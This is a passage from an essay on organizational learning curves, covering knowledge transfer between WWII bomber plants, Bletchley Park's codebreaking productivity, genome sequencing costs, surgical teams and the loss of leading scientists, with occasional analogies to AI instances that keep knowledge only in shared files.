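Losing a small share of what a plant has learned can erase much of its experience. In Johnstone's example, a lead plant takes 20,000 hours for its first airplane and, on an 80% curve, 3,986 for its 150th. A new plant that loses 20% of this learning takes 7,188 hours for its first airplane, about as long as the lead plant took for its 24th. The new plant keeps four-fifths of the reduction in hours but loses the equivalent of 126 airplanes of experience, because the last hours saved on a learning curve take the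 most airplanes to achieve.

| Bomber and lead plant | New plant | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| B-17, Boeing in Seattle | Vega, Burbank | 2% |
| | Douglas, Long Beach | 12% |
| B-24, Consolidated in San Diego | Consolidated, Fort Worth | 3% |
| | Douglas, Tulsa | 47% |
| | North American, Dallas | 54% |
| | Ford, Willow Run | 106% |
| B-29, Boeing in Wichita | Boeing, Renton | 14% |
| | Martin, Omaha | 36% |
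| | Bell, Marietta | 49% |

The average loss was 36%. Johnstone attributes the differences mainly to how well the lead plant passed on its knowledge. For the B-17, a committee of company and government representatives coordinated the release of drawings, inspection criteria, production schedules and purchases of materials. It also collected lessons from all three companies. If one of them or its suppliers simplified a part, the committee recommended the new design to the others, so Boeing could also adopt improvements made by the other two.

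Fort Worth and Renton did well for a different reason. Both belonged to the same company as the lead plant and began with a group of managers and engineers from existing plants, who brought much of the knowledge with them. The low losses there do not show that drawings and tools would have been enough.

The B-24 companies had no coordinating committee, and Ford had particular trouble with the drawings. Consolidated's drawings of individual parts did not always agree with its loft boards, the full-size patterns for the shape of the airframe. Skilled workers in San Diego resolved these differences on the shop floor. Ford wanted parts that fitted without adjustment, so it could not rely on such fixes and had to redo 30,000 drawings. It also made 21,000 jigs and fixtures but eventually used only 11,000 because of drawing errors and constant design changes.

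Ford had rejected Consolidated's methods from the beginning. Its manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, visited San Diego in 1940 and compared the B-24 to a suit that a tailor cuts and fits by hand. Some of the 106% loss therefore reflects Ford's choice to start again with a different process. Ford's workers eventually built the B-24 with less labour per pound than workers at any other B-24 plant, including San Diego's.

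North American then had similar problems with Ford. Its Dallas plant received inadequate drawings and late notice of design changes, and ended up redrawing everything Ford had sent.

The B-29 companies also had a committee, but they still lost up to 49%. The airplane was a highly experimental design that kept changing, some of the original companies dropped out, and five more supplied major parts. Johnstone's explanations are plausible, but they come from the histories of nine plants that differed in many ways, including how capable the companies were initially. For example, Vega and Douglas already made aircraft when they received Boeing's drawings.

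Eight of the nine new plants reached the lead plant's learning curve at some point, and three (Vega, Douglas at Long Beach, and Ford) eventually used less labour per pound than it did. But all nine made hundreds or thousands of airplanes, so they had plenty of time to learn for themselves. Johnstone doubts that they could have caught up in a run of 50 or 100.

He also examined six more recent cases of aircraft components, whose details he keeps confidential. The average loss was 37%, even though every lead plant had made a strong effort to transfer its knowledge. A 2002 study by the research institute RAND looked at interruptions in production. It assumed that during a long break a plant loses the gains due to its shop workers but can keep those due to better methods. The amount kept averaged 64%, with individual figures from 30% to 88%. Given that wide range, the close match between the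 average losses of 37% and 36% is probably a coincidence. Both results suggest that much of what a plant learns can survive without its original workers or be passed on to others, though how much depends heavily on the case.

### If the workers could not learn

The car plant is the most encouraging case for AI instances with fixed weights. If an engineer fixes a faulty step, the next worker benefits without having to know about the fault, and an instance would benefit in the same way from a corrected tool or script. An instance could also help find such faults by reporting problems it notices during a session. But it would need written instructions for whatever the new car workers picked up by watching the first shift for a week.

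AI instances would largely avoid Lockheed's main problem, because they do not resign or move to better jobs, and a company can run fewer of them during a slump and more afterwards without retraining any. In the decay equation, what an instance works out in its context has a δ of zero from one session to the next unless the harness saves it. A saved file has a δ of one for as long as the file and the work stay the same, although the shared memories of AI agents can deteriorate in other ways. When the work changed to building the L-1011-500, experience with a very similar aircraft was worth only about 70% as much as experience with the new one. Notes about an old version of a product could lose value just as suddenly, and they could also mislead an instance that has no other experience of the job.

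The shipyards' experience suggests that copying the records once, at the start, is not enough. A group of AI instances with its own files would start with everything in the original copy but miss what other groups learned later. The B-17 committee avoided this by continuing to circulate improvements among all the plants. Sharing improvements should be easier for AI instances because they can all read the same file, but someone or something still has to decide which changes are worth adopting.

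Consolidated's drawings would be a harder problem. They contained errors, and they worked in San Diego only because the people using them knew how to deal with those errors. No one had written that knowledge down. An AI instance may have enough general knowledge to fill some of these gaps, but it would have to fill them again in each session unless it corrected the record. Ford did correct the record, at great expense, and its plant eventually used less labour per pound than San Diego. But its workers were also learning, so the case does not show how much the better drawings and tools would have helped a workforce that could not learn.

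## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, was the wartime base of Britain's Government Code and Cypher School, which read enemy radio messages. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, about thirty people assembled there in September 1939, and almost 9,000 worked there by 1945. The codebreakers faced an enemy who altered his ciphers to keep them out, so a method that had worked for months could fail overnight. The aircraft factories also had to cope with changes to their product, but nobody made those changes to stop them working.

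### Enigma, cribs and bombes

The German armed forces protected most of their radio messages with Enigma, a portable machine that looked like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and a set of rotating wheels and lit up a different letter on a panel. At least one wheel moved with every key press, so pressing the same key again usually gave another letter. A receiving operator with an identical machine set up the same way could type in the cipher text and read off the original.

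The daily key was the set of basic settings for a given day: which wheels to use and in what order, how to set the ring on each wheel, and which letters to connect on the plugboard. A three-wheel machine had more than a thousand million million possible settings. Each network of users had its own printed tables of settings. The codebreakers also called each network a "key" and gave it a name such as Red, Orange or Shark. They counted finding a network's settings for a day as a break, and could then generally read its other messages from that day.

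To find the settings, the codebreakers usually needed a crib, a guess at the German text behind part of a message. Many cribs came from routine messages. A station that reported the weather every morning, for example, might begin each report the same way. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, which helped the codebreakers work out where a crib fit in the message. If the crib was WETTER ("weather") and the third letter of the cipher text was T, the crib could not start at the first letter, because its third letter is also T.

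A bombe was an electromechanical machine that tested a crib against the possible settings. One run tested one order of the wheels, and the bombe stopped at any position that fitted the crib. Staff then checked each stop, since many were coincidences. The German army and air force chose three wheels out of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders. The navy chose from eight, which gives 336. Hut 6 worked on army and air force Enigma and Hut 8 on naval Enigma.

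### An American bombe unit

The clearest measurements of improvement come from the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, a US Army unit that ran bombes for Bletchley. The unit's report, reproduced on the history website Codes and Ciphers, gives the average number of runs per machine per day. The unit started on 7 May 1944 with one bombe, while its operators, checkers and repairmen were still in training, and eventually had ten. The average rose from 32 runs on 14 May to 73.3 on 6 May 1945, so the machine time per run fell from 45 minutes to just under 20.

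Because the figure is an average per machine, adding bombes would not by itself have raised it. Training, maintenance and the type of job could all affect it. A crib that needed testing on many wheel orders let the operators do many runs after plugging the machine once, while short jobs required more plugging per run.

Repairs explain little of the increase in the final months. The bombes were out of action for 247.5 hours in January 1945 and 69 hours in April, which the report credits to the engineers' growing ability. But with ten machines, downtime fell only from about 3% of the available time to 1%. Mistakes became less common relative to the amount of work. Staff had to repeat between 5.2 and 8.5 runs per machine per day throughout, which would have been 16–27% of all runs at the start and 7–12% at the end.

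The British bombe stations were improving as well. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal account from the end of the war, lists monthly totals for all the standard bombes. In May 1944 an average of 75 machines completed 88,780 runs, or about 38 per machine per day. The Americans therefore began about 16% below that average, and by their own report they finished about 25% above the British. Their output rose by 129% in absolute terms and by about half relative to the other stations, so on a logarithmic scale roughly half of their improvement was common to all the stations. This calculation is rough because it compares one week with a monthly average and the totals may include the Americans' own machines.

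The speed of the bombes limited how many runs they could make each day. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, reports that a three-wheel bombe took about 17 hours to test 60 wheel orders, which is 17 minutes each, or at most 85 runs a day. If the American machines ran at this speed, the unit had cut the time between runs from about 28 minutes to less than 3 and could save little more. As at Boeing's bomber plant, the gain came mostly from reducing idle time.

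We can also estimate a progress ratio. With ten bombes for most of the year, the unit would have completed roughly 200,000 runs, nearly ten doublings of its first week's work. That implies a ratio of about 92%, close to the 90% that Hirschmann reported for work paced mostly by machines. This is only a rough estimate, because it relies on two points of the curve and an assumed total.

The standard bombes together made 68,944 runs in September 1943, with 62 machines in action, and 204,114 in December 1944, with 128. Runs per machine per day rose from 37 to 51. The added machines account for about two-thirds of the growth in total runs. The average job needed just under ten runs in both months, so longer jobs do not explain the rest.

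The Hut 6 history attributes the improvement largely to better communication between sections and to the statistics themselves. From 1943 each station sent in a daily record of its jobs, which kept drawing attention to delays and gave people a chance to change their routines. The average wait between receiving a job and starting its first run fell from 29 minutes in May 1943 to 21 in July 1944. But the history says that runs increased in November 1944 because Hut 8 had stopped using these machines, so the mix of customers affected the figures too.

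### Monthly breaks and the missing overall curve

Runs measure how busy the bombes were, not how many keys they helped to break. The Hut 6 history notes some monthly totals for breaks, for the message parts that radio operators intercepted, and for the receiving sets in use:

| Period | Message parts intercepted in a month | Receiving sets | Breaks in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1940–Oct 1941 | – | – | 79 |
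| Dec 1941–July 1942 | 64,000 | 200 | 160, later 241 |
| Aug 1942–Mar 1943 | 83,000 | 300 | – |
| Apr–Oct 1943 | 93,000 | – | 412 |
| Nov 1943–May 1944 | 100,000, later 125,000 | 500 | 717 |
| June–Nov 1944 | 140,000, later 156,000 | 600 | 945 |
| Dec 1944–May 1945 | – | – | 478 |

Monthly breaks roughly quadrupled between the first half of 1942 and the second half of 1944, but the number of receiving sets tripled and the number of bombes grew faster than the number of breaks, so breaks per bombe fell. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) reports that Bletchley had 16 bombes in December 1941, four of them out of order. In August 1944 it had an average of 97 standard bombes in action, as well as special ones and help from American naval bombes.

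The Hut 6 staff could have known as much as before and still made fewer breaks, so the decline does not show that they had become worse at their work. They had broken only 8 different keys by the end of 1940, but the number reached 25 a year later and 170 by the end of 1944, and some of the later keys offered hardly any usable cribs. The drop to 478 breaks near the end of the war came after the Germans had started to encode their call signs, change frequencies and stop operators from choosing predictable settings.

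None of these sources supports a single productivity curve for all of Bletchley Park. The amount of work depends on how it is counted. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, gives about 40,000 messages intercepted in the United Kingdom in November 1942. Copeland gives about 39,000 Enigma messages deciphered each month that year, and Hut 6 counted 83,000 intercepted parts in a month around the same time. The staff totals include people who translated, typed or worked on other ciphers. Smith also recounts the organization theorist Christopher Grey's view that different sections ran on different principles. Machine operators did closely organized, repetitive work, while the codebreakers kept much of the freedom of a university, so a combined curve would mix very different kinds of learning.

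### Crib records, indexes and specialists

Codebreakers could learn good cribs only by reading messages, and at first Hut 8 had hardly any to read. Frank Birch, who led the naval intelligence section in Hut 4, believed in August 1940 that his staff's cribs were 90% certain. Erskine writes that these "certain cribs" became a joke among the codebreakers. Birch wanted them to use cribs with 100,000 possible answers, but testing those would have taken at least eight months. Each success made the next one easier, because the decoded messages showed what German operators actually wrote.

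The Hut 6 history describes this process for Corncrake, an army key that carried messages about tests of the V-2 rocket. In May 1944 a codebreaker noticed a "cilli", a sequence of predictable wheel settings that a careless operator had chosen. Most such inspections came to nothing, but this one broke the key for one day. As it usually did with new keys, Hut 6 then assigned Corncrake to a "parent", one person who looked after it. Traffic analysts, who studied call signs and routes, could already identify the three stations and sort the messages by sender and recipient. Hut 6 had broken more than a dozen days by slower methods before someone noticed that many messages to one station opened with the same form of address. This crib broke three days in one week and eight in the next, and it eventually produced two-thirds of all the Corncrake breaks. The history concludes that the best way into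 a key often becomes obvious only after codebreakers have solved a good number of days by worse methods.

Experience with one key also helped with others. Hut 6 staff knew roughly which wordings to try when a routine morning message appeared on Jerboa, a key connected with flying bombs, because they had seen similar messages elsewhere. They then used variations of that message to break 20 days' traffic from July and August 1944.

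Keeping such knowledge took deliberate work. Hut 6 had a Crib Room from 1940 and later issued regular crib reports. One person took charge of naming Hut 6's keys, to prevent two sections from using the same name for different things. In the section that worked on Tunny, a different German cipher, five linguists formed a Cribs Watch to cover three shifts. They reread finished decodes for possible cribs, passed these on, and filed examples, according to a section history on Codes and Ciphers.

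Some records could save a newcomer from learning the original lesson. Erskine reports that about 90% of genuine messages in naval Enigma contained EINS, the German for "one". Staff used the day's wheel order and plugboard to encipher the word at 16,900 machine positions, then searched the day's messages for any entry in the resulting catalogue. About one match in four was correct. *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma* (Codes and Ciphers) traces the catalogue's first use to early 1940, when Alan Turing and Peter Twinn were working on messages from 1938. Someone searching for matches did not need to know German or how anyone had discovered that EINS was so common, so this kind of record would be ideal for an AI instance with fixed weights.

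Procedures made routine work similarly easy to pass on. The American bombe unit wrote down what a checker had to read out over the telephone when a subsidiary part of a machine was involved in a stop, and how the operations room should log and number the result. Crypto Cellar Research's *Home Waters Enigma*, an edition of a top-secret wartime document, contains a diagram of the steps for breaking a new day of Dolphin, the main naval key. Hut 6 prepared a training syllabus in 1943. But people with the right background could sometimes start with much less instruction. Joan Clarke, a young mathematician, began testing bombe results in June 1940 after only a very sketchy introduction to Enigma, and soon helped break three days of naval messages.

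Records were less useful when the enemy's habits changed. In 1942 Hut 6 found that concentration camps were sending daily statistics in a simple number code. The SS derived this code from the plugboard settings for Orange, one of its Enigma keys, so anyone who solved the code knew the settings. Hut 6 also discovered that a weather report from Kraków ended with the times of sunrise and sunset, which it could calculate from an almanac. It broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month from May 1942 to January 1943. The SS then moved the statistics from radio to landlines, for reasons that had nothing to do with Hut 6, and the average fell to 7 days a month from February to August. The weather report later became less useful too, as its senders left out the times.

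A police key called Roulette shows the limits of keeping full records. Hut 6 usually broke it when the police sent the same message in Enigma and in a weaker hand cipher that Bletchley could read. In September 1944 the police adopted a better hand cipher, and monthly breaks fell from 12 in August to 2 in September, 1 in October and 0 in November. Hut 6 had recorded anything that might serve as a crib, but when its staff put all this material together, it gave them little hope. Breaks resumed mainly because another section learned to read much of the new hand cipher.

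### Machines, captured papers and clerks

More bombes could substitute for skill. In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes, only one of them generally available to Hut 8, so testing all 336 naval wheel orders would have taken almost seven days. Turing had invented a statistical method, Banburismus, that compared pairs of messages to reduce the number of orders to between three and sixty. It was difficult and required tables that the German navy used to disguise its message settings. By June 1943 about 70 three-wheel bombes were in service and could test every order if necessary. Hut 8 formally abandoned Banburismus that September, although its expertise had not decayed, because the bombes had made the method unnecessary.

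Captured papers were even more important for naval Enigma. Banburismus first worked in November 1940, on messages from 8 May that Hugh Foss solved after others had given up. Codes and Ciphers' *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* attributes the long delay to incomplete tables, a lack of cribs and the many dummy messages. In 1941 the Royal Navy seized the June and July settings from two German weather ships. Hut 8 could then read two months of messages without solving them, and it learned enough from them to break Dolphin by its own methods from the beginning of August. Erskine estimates that the captured settings brought that break forward by about two months. The codebreakers' later progress came partly from learning, which the captures sped up.

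German mistakes also contributed. Predictable settings, repeated messages and the plugboard code on Orange all revealed information that correct procedures would have protected. Codebreakers needed experience to recognise these mistakes, so the credit is hard to divide between their skill and the enemy's carelessness.

Sometimes the main limit was a shortage of staff. On 21 October 1941 Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and P. S. Milner-Barry asked the prime minister for more people in their *Letter to Winston Churchill* (1941). They explained that the punched-card section had stopped working at night because it was short of staff. Hut 8 needed the cards for Banburismus, which took about 75,000 of them for 500 messages of average length. The closure delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. To restart the night shift, the section needed about twenty more clerks,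 who could be untrained. Hut 6 had been unable to decode air force messages from the Middle East in full since May, and asked for about twenty trained typists. Churchill ordered that they should have all they wanted "on extreme priority".

If the clerks arrived and the delay disappeared, a graph of output would show a jump that looked like learning, although nobody would have found a better way to break keys. By 1943 the staff shortage in Hut 6 was less urgent. Milner-Barry, who had become its head, later thanked a large group of Americans for their work in a letter on Codes and Ciphers. He admitted that he had viewed their arrival with consternation because the hut did not seem to need immediate reinforcements.

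### The loss of the U-boat key in 1942

According to *Enigma ciphers*, a guide to the U-boat keys, German submarines in the Atlantic used Dolphin until 5 October 1941, when they moved to a separate key that Bletchley called Shark. On 1 February 1942 they began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel for Shark, and Hut 8 could not read the key for more than ten months.

The new wheel did not surprise Hut 8, which had worked out its wiring in December 1941. But the wheel multiplied the number of positions to test by 26, so trying 60 wheel orders could take 442 hours instead of 17. It also ruled out Banburismus, which would have needed about 7,800 messages a day, far more than any four-wheel key carried.

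The worst setback was the loss of cribs, the known original text of enciphered messages. U-boats shortened their weather reports with a code book before enciphering them on Enigma. German shore stations then broadcast the same data in a weather cipher that another Bletchley section, Hut 10, could read. Hut 8 used a captured copy of the code book to turn Hut 10's data back into the exact text that the U-boat had enciphered. On 20 January 1942 the German navy introduced a second edition of the book, and the old copy could no longer supply these cribs.

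Most of what the codebreakers knew was still correct. They knew the wiring of all the wheels and how to build a test from a crib. Hut 10 could still read the weather cipher, and Hut 8 was still breaking Dolphin. But they lacked an essential link between these pieces of knowledge. This loss was very different from the gradual organizational forgetting at Lockheed, because the people and the files remained but one file had gone out of date in a day. An AI agent's stored notes can go out of date in the same way.

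On 30 October 1942 Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and a sixteen-year-old canteen assistant, Tommy Brown, recovered the second edition of the weather book from U-559, a submarine sinking near Port Said. Fasson and Grazier drowned. The book reached Hut 8 on 24 November. After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers found that U-boats set the fourth wheel to a neutral position when they sent weather reports, which made the machine work like the old three-wheel version. Existing bombes could then test the cribs in hours. On 13 December the codebreakers sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

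The capture ended the blackout, but only because Hut 8 and Hut 10 could still use the information from the book. Erskine believes that without the capture nobody could have broken Shark before four-wheel bombes became available in June 1943, if then. We cannot test that claim, but it is plausible because experienced people had failed for ten months.

Hut 8 faced nearly the same problem again on 10 March 1943, when a third edition of the weather book came into force. Its staff warned the Admiralty that they might be unable to read Shark for months. They were reading it again within nine days, with the help of another code book from U-559, which the submarines used to report convoy sightings. The staff knew earlier reports well enough to guess parts of new ones, and these guesses served as very short cribs. They broke Shark on 90 of the 112 days up to the end of June. Experience helped them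 recover faster than in 1942, but this time they also already had the code book they needed.

Even with the first four-wheel bombes, some Shark keys from July and August 1943 took up to 26 days to solve. From September, as large numbers of American naval bombes entered service, the codebreakers generally broke Shark within 24 hours. At the end of the year the work moved to the US Navy's codebreaking unit in Washington, which lacked Hut 8's long experience with Shark but had more bombes and more reliable ones.

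## Research laboratories and teams that learn together

Research has no standard unit of output comparable to an aircraft factory's airplanes or a codebreaking unit's broken keys. A laboratory's tenth project may have little in common with its ninth, so comparing the time they took reveals little about whether the laboratory has improved. Publication counts are also a poor measure, because one paper can matter more than fifty others and it may take years to find out which. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, so a laboratory's output may fall because the remaining problems are harder, even though its members have become better at the work.

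These problems are smaller where a laboratory repeats the same procedure many times, as genome sequencing centres do.

### Genome sequencing centres

Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its chemical units, or bases. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and machines can read only short pieces at a time. A centre breaks the DNA into pieces, prepares and reads them several times, and uses software to assemble the overlapping results. Most of this work is the same for any organism, so the cost of reading a million bases (a megabase) is a reasonable unit cost.

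Collins, Morgan and Patrinos report in *The Human Genome Project* that the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s could read about 1,000 bases a day. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres together read 1,000 bases a second, more than 4,000 times as many per centre. This increase is weak evidence about the effect of practice, because people in the earlier laboratories worked largely by hand and the later centres used automated production lines.

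The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded many of the American centres, has collected their costs since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give these figures, among others:

| Date | Type of machine | Cost per megabase | Estimated cost per human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Capillary | $5,292 | $95.3 million |
| October 2004 | Capillary | $1,029 | $18.5 million |
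| October 2007 | Capillary | $397 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | Second-generation | $3.81 | $343,000 |
| October 2015 | Second-generation | $0.014 | $1,245 |

The last column is a calculation, since the centres sequenced few whole human genomes in the early years:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × number of times the machines read each base

The capillary machines read each base six times on average. The second-generation machines produced shorter pieces, which are harder to assemble, so the calculation assumes 30 readings of each base. The cost per megabase fell 104-fold in the year after October 2007, but the cost per genome fell only 21-fold.

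New machines clearly caused most of that drop, because no team becomes 21 times better through a year's practice. Later, the estimated cost per genome fell by only 29% in the three years from April 2012 to April 2015, then by 68% in three months as the centres brought in new high-throughput machines. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, also attribute most of the large reductions to new machines, especially after about 2007. They credit the centres with smaller but significant savings from their own inventiveness, larger scale and more efficient use of the machines.

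The capillary period, when costs fell 13-fold in six years, looks more like ordinary learning, but the fall was too steep for the classic 80% curve. On that curve, a 13-fold fall takes nearly 12 doublings of cumulative output, or about a 3,000-fold increase. NHGRI's sequencing budgets stayed below $200 million a year, enough for fewer than a million megabases over those six years even if the centres had spent everything on production. That would be a 3,000-fold increase only if the centres had read no more than about 300 megabases, a tenth of one human genome, before September 2001, and by then they had already helped to produce a draft of the whole genome.

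The equipment and chemistry also kept changing during this period, which is part of the explanation. In *Process Improvement as a Catalyst for Innovation*, Nicol describes the work at the Broad Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he directed sequencing operations. From 1998 to 2002, its staff used a process with 16 transfers, each of which could introduce variation. From 2002 to 2006, they used a process with two transfers and a newer model of sequencing machine. But the staff had drawn on many lessons from the old process to design the new one, so practice and new technology are not fully separate causes.

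Changes in accounting may also have lowered the curve. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the reported costs included technology and software development until about 2004. NHGRI then switched to "production only" costs, which left out major development projects. Costs still fell by 61% in the three years after October 2004, so the switch cannot explain the whole decline. But the curve omits much of what the centres spent on learning to sequence more cheaply, just as Boeing's direct labour hours omitted its planners' work.

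NHGRI also funded fewer centres over time, with twelve in 2000 and only three from 2008 to 2015. Collins and colleagues write that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent agency, phased out centres that did not reach the most ambitious levels of production and cost efficiency. Removing the most expensive centres would lower the average cost even if none of the others improved.

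Even in such repetitive work, cost comparisons depend on the quality of the result. NHGRI estimated that a second human reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003, and that a high-quality draft cost about $14 million in 2006, or 72% less. A draft has more gaps and errors than a finished sequence, which would have cost $20–25 million in 2006. The fall for comparable quality was therefore closer to 50–60%.

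### What the centres learned

Some of the savings came from organizing the work better. John Sulston, who directed Britain's Sanger Centre, recalled that "at first everyone did everything", as in the small groups that had sequenced DNA by hand. Collins and colleagues report that the centres then learned to hire people with different skills and divide the work among them.

Nicol gives a more detailed example from a group at the Broad that prepared DNA for sequencing. In 2004 the group found that most of its risks came from how it arranged its work. Some equipment was in other rooms, and workers made repeated trips to fetch supplies. The group gave workstations their own equipment and colour-coded kits of chemicals. Technicians and laboratory assistants designed the final layout of one workstation. Manual working time fell by 34%, the cost of materials by 35%, and the number of points where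 someone could mix up samples from 71 to 36. These gains did not depend on new sequencing machines, but they applied to one group and do not show how much the cost of sequencing each base fell.

Written records helped too. In the summer of 2004, a batch of an essential enzyme mixture from General Electric (GE) failed a routine check. The Broad's development staff had already studied several ways the process could fail, and the results closely resembled those of a mixture that had become too warm, so they first suspected the shipment. When a second batch failed even though its temperature tags showed no problem, the two organizations traced the fault to a cold room at GE. The diagnosis took about five weeks, but production never suffered because the Broad had enough of an older batch in stock. A new employee who read the earlier test results could also have linked the failure to warming.

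The centres also shared what they learned. From 1998 the five largest held a weekly conference call, and one of them would spend part of it presenting an advance in automation, laboratory methods or analysis. The calls were awkward at first because the centres had recently been competing for the same money. They resembled the committee that circulated improvements among the B-17 plants.

Even so, improvement was not automatic. New capillary machines that arrived in 1999 performed poorly in large-scale production for the first few months. A centre could also do well on cost but still be slow. Repenning (2017), in *Creating Pull in Knowledge work*, reports that the Broad's operations took more than 120 days to complete an order in 2012, after years of steeply falling sequencing costs.

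### Surgical teams with the same training

Teamwork matters more in an operating room than in a sequencing centre, where machines do much of the work. Hospitals that adopt the same operation also provide many more comparable cases than research projects do. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) studied hospitals that were adopting a minimally invasive form of heart surgery. The study compares teams learning a defined procedure, so it is not evidence about scientific discovery, but it is relevant to laboratories, which often have to learn a new technique as a group.

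The sample covered 660 patients at 16 hospitals, according to *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), an account by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. All the hospitals had excellent reputations and sent staff to the same three-day training session. Pisano and colleagues measured how long each operation took and adjusted the times to make them comparable. Operations generally became faster as a hospital did more of them, but the rate of improvement differed significantly between hospitals.

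One of the fastest-learning hospitals was slower than average for its first seven cases. By case 40 its estimated time was 143 minutes, the shortest of any hospital, while the slowest hospital's was 305. By case 50 the fast hospital's estimate had fallen to about 132 minutes, compared with an average of 220. If its times followed Wright's formula, the fall between cases 40 and 50 would imply a progress ratio of about 78%, which is close to the classic aircraft curve but relies on two rounded estimates. The sample had only about 41 patients per hospital, so the comparisons at case 50 probably go beyond the number of cases some hospitals had done.

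The new operation gave nurses and other staff larger roles than they had in conventional heart surgery. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2000), in *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams*, drew on 165 interviews at the 16 hospitals and found that the technology disrupted very precise routines, so the teams had to relearn how to work together. Their experience of conventional heart surgery was not enough, and could even have encouraged habits that did not suit the new operation.

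The fast learner was a community hospital whose surgeon chose people who had worked well together before. The staff who attended the training session did the first 15 operations together before anyone new joined, and they discussed the work across departments before the first case. A famous academic hospital, one of the worst performers, chose its team largely by availability. Only three of the four core members who had trained were present for the first operation. The surgeon also said that he tried to do something new in every case, which left the others with less to repeat.

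This explanation is plausible, but the two hospitals differed in more than how they managed their teams, and Pisano and colleagues did not assign hospitals to keep or change their teams. A surgeon who prepares carefully may also operate faster for other reasons. The statistical evidence that hospitals with the same amount of experience can learn at different rates is stronger than the evidence for what caused the difference.

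Evidence on individual surgeons also suggests that part of their skill depends on the team or hospital. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a 2006 study by Huckman and Pisano, which found that heart surgeons performed better at a hospital when they had recently done more operations there. Operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. Huckman and Pisano suggest that familiarity with a hospital's resources may be the reason, though they call their evidence for this preliminary.

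### When a leading scientist dies

Research also depends on ideas and judgement that a group may never write down. To find out how much of this one person holds, a study needs scientists who leave for reasons unrelated to how well their work is going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent academic scientists who had died prematurely and unexpectedly, and followed the output of their coauthors.

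The collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. A leading scientist can have dozens of collaborators, so their combined loss could equal the full output of several people. The estimate was sensitive to the details of the study. A 2007 draft, which included 137 scientists, put the decline at 8–18%.

Collaborators' output may have declined because they lost practical help, a useful contact or a source of ideas. If practical help mattered most, people who worked near the dead scientist should have lost the most, and if contacts mattered most, the loss should have depended mainly on social ties. Azoulay and colleagues found that closeness in research interests made more difference than physical or social closeness. UC San Diego, where coauthor Graff Zivin worked, similarly reported that output fell more sharply the more a collaborator's field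 overlapped with the star's. The results therefore fit a loss of ideas best, although they do not rule out some loss of help or contacts.

The timing also fits this explanation. According to MIT's *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), a news release on that year's version of the study, the death did not disrupt current collaborations, and the effects appeared only several years later. Colleagues can usually finish a project whose main ideas they already have, but it may be harder to replace the suggestions that would have led to the next one.

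*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the subfields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely. Their collaborators published much less in those subfields afterwards, but the number of articles by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average. These extra articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield. The dominant scientist and a close circle of colleagues may have discouraged newcomers. Accumulated experience can therefore help a group produce more of its usual work while making it harder for different ideas to gain attention.

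These studies show that some research knowledge depends on particular people, unlike at the car plant, where the second shift started at the first shift's defect rate. They do not measure a laboratory's learning curve, because they followed individual collaborators rather than whole laboratories. The scientists who died were also far from typical. In most academic laboratories, the leader stays while students and junior researchers leave every few years. Laboratories may lose bench skills and knowledge of failed experiments when they leave, and those losses would not show up in studies of leaders' deaths.

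### Better laboratories and harder problems

If laboratories keep learning, each researcher might be expected to contribute more to progress over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, find the opposite across a range of industries, products and firms. They divide progress into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

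Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher contributes, not the number of papers or experiments. The density of components on computer chips has kept doubling at a steady pace, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its level then. In a passage quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years for the US economy as a whole.

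Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, asks why a constant percentage gain per researcher should be the benchmark. Suppose 10 researchers raise a machine's output from 100 units to 110, and years later 40 researchers raise it from 1,000 to 1,100. The percentage gain per researcher has fallen from 1% to 0.25%, but the number of units each one adds has risen from 1 to 2.5. Bloom and colleagues' percentage measure is the right one for working out how many researchers it takes to sustain a given growth rate, but a fall in it does not show that today's researchers are less capable.

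A laboratory can become more capable while its field becomes harder. Imagine one that completes the same number of projects every year and keeps everything it learns. On an 80% curve, its time per project would fall steadily if the problems stayed equally difficult. Now suppose that the work each new problem requires doubles every 13 years, a pace borrowed from the estimate for the whole economy. If projects take 1,000 hours in the first year, the time in year t is:

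hours per project = 1,000 × t^(−0.322) × 2^((t−1)/13)

| Year | Hours if problems stay equally difficult | Hours if difficulty doubles every 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 562 | 733 |
| 13 | 438 | 830 |
| 26 | 350 | 1,329 |

The laboratory keeps improving, and in year 26 it could do one of its first-year projects in about a third of the original time. But its hours per project stop falling after about six years and eventually exceed the starting level, because at a steady pace of work each doubling of experience takes longer than the last, while project difficulty keeps doubling every 13 years. Real laboratories also lose people and knowledge, which would make the hours start rising sooner. New instruments could delay the rise.

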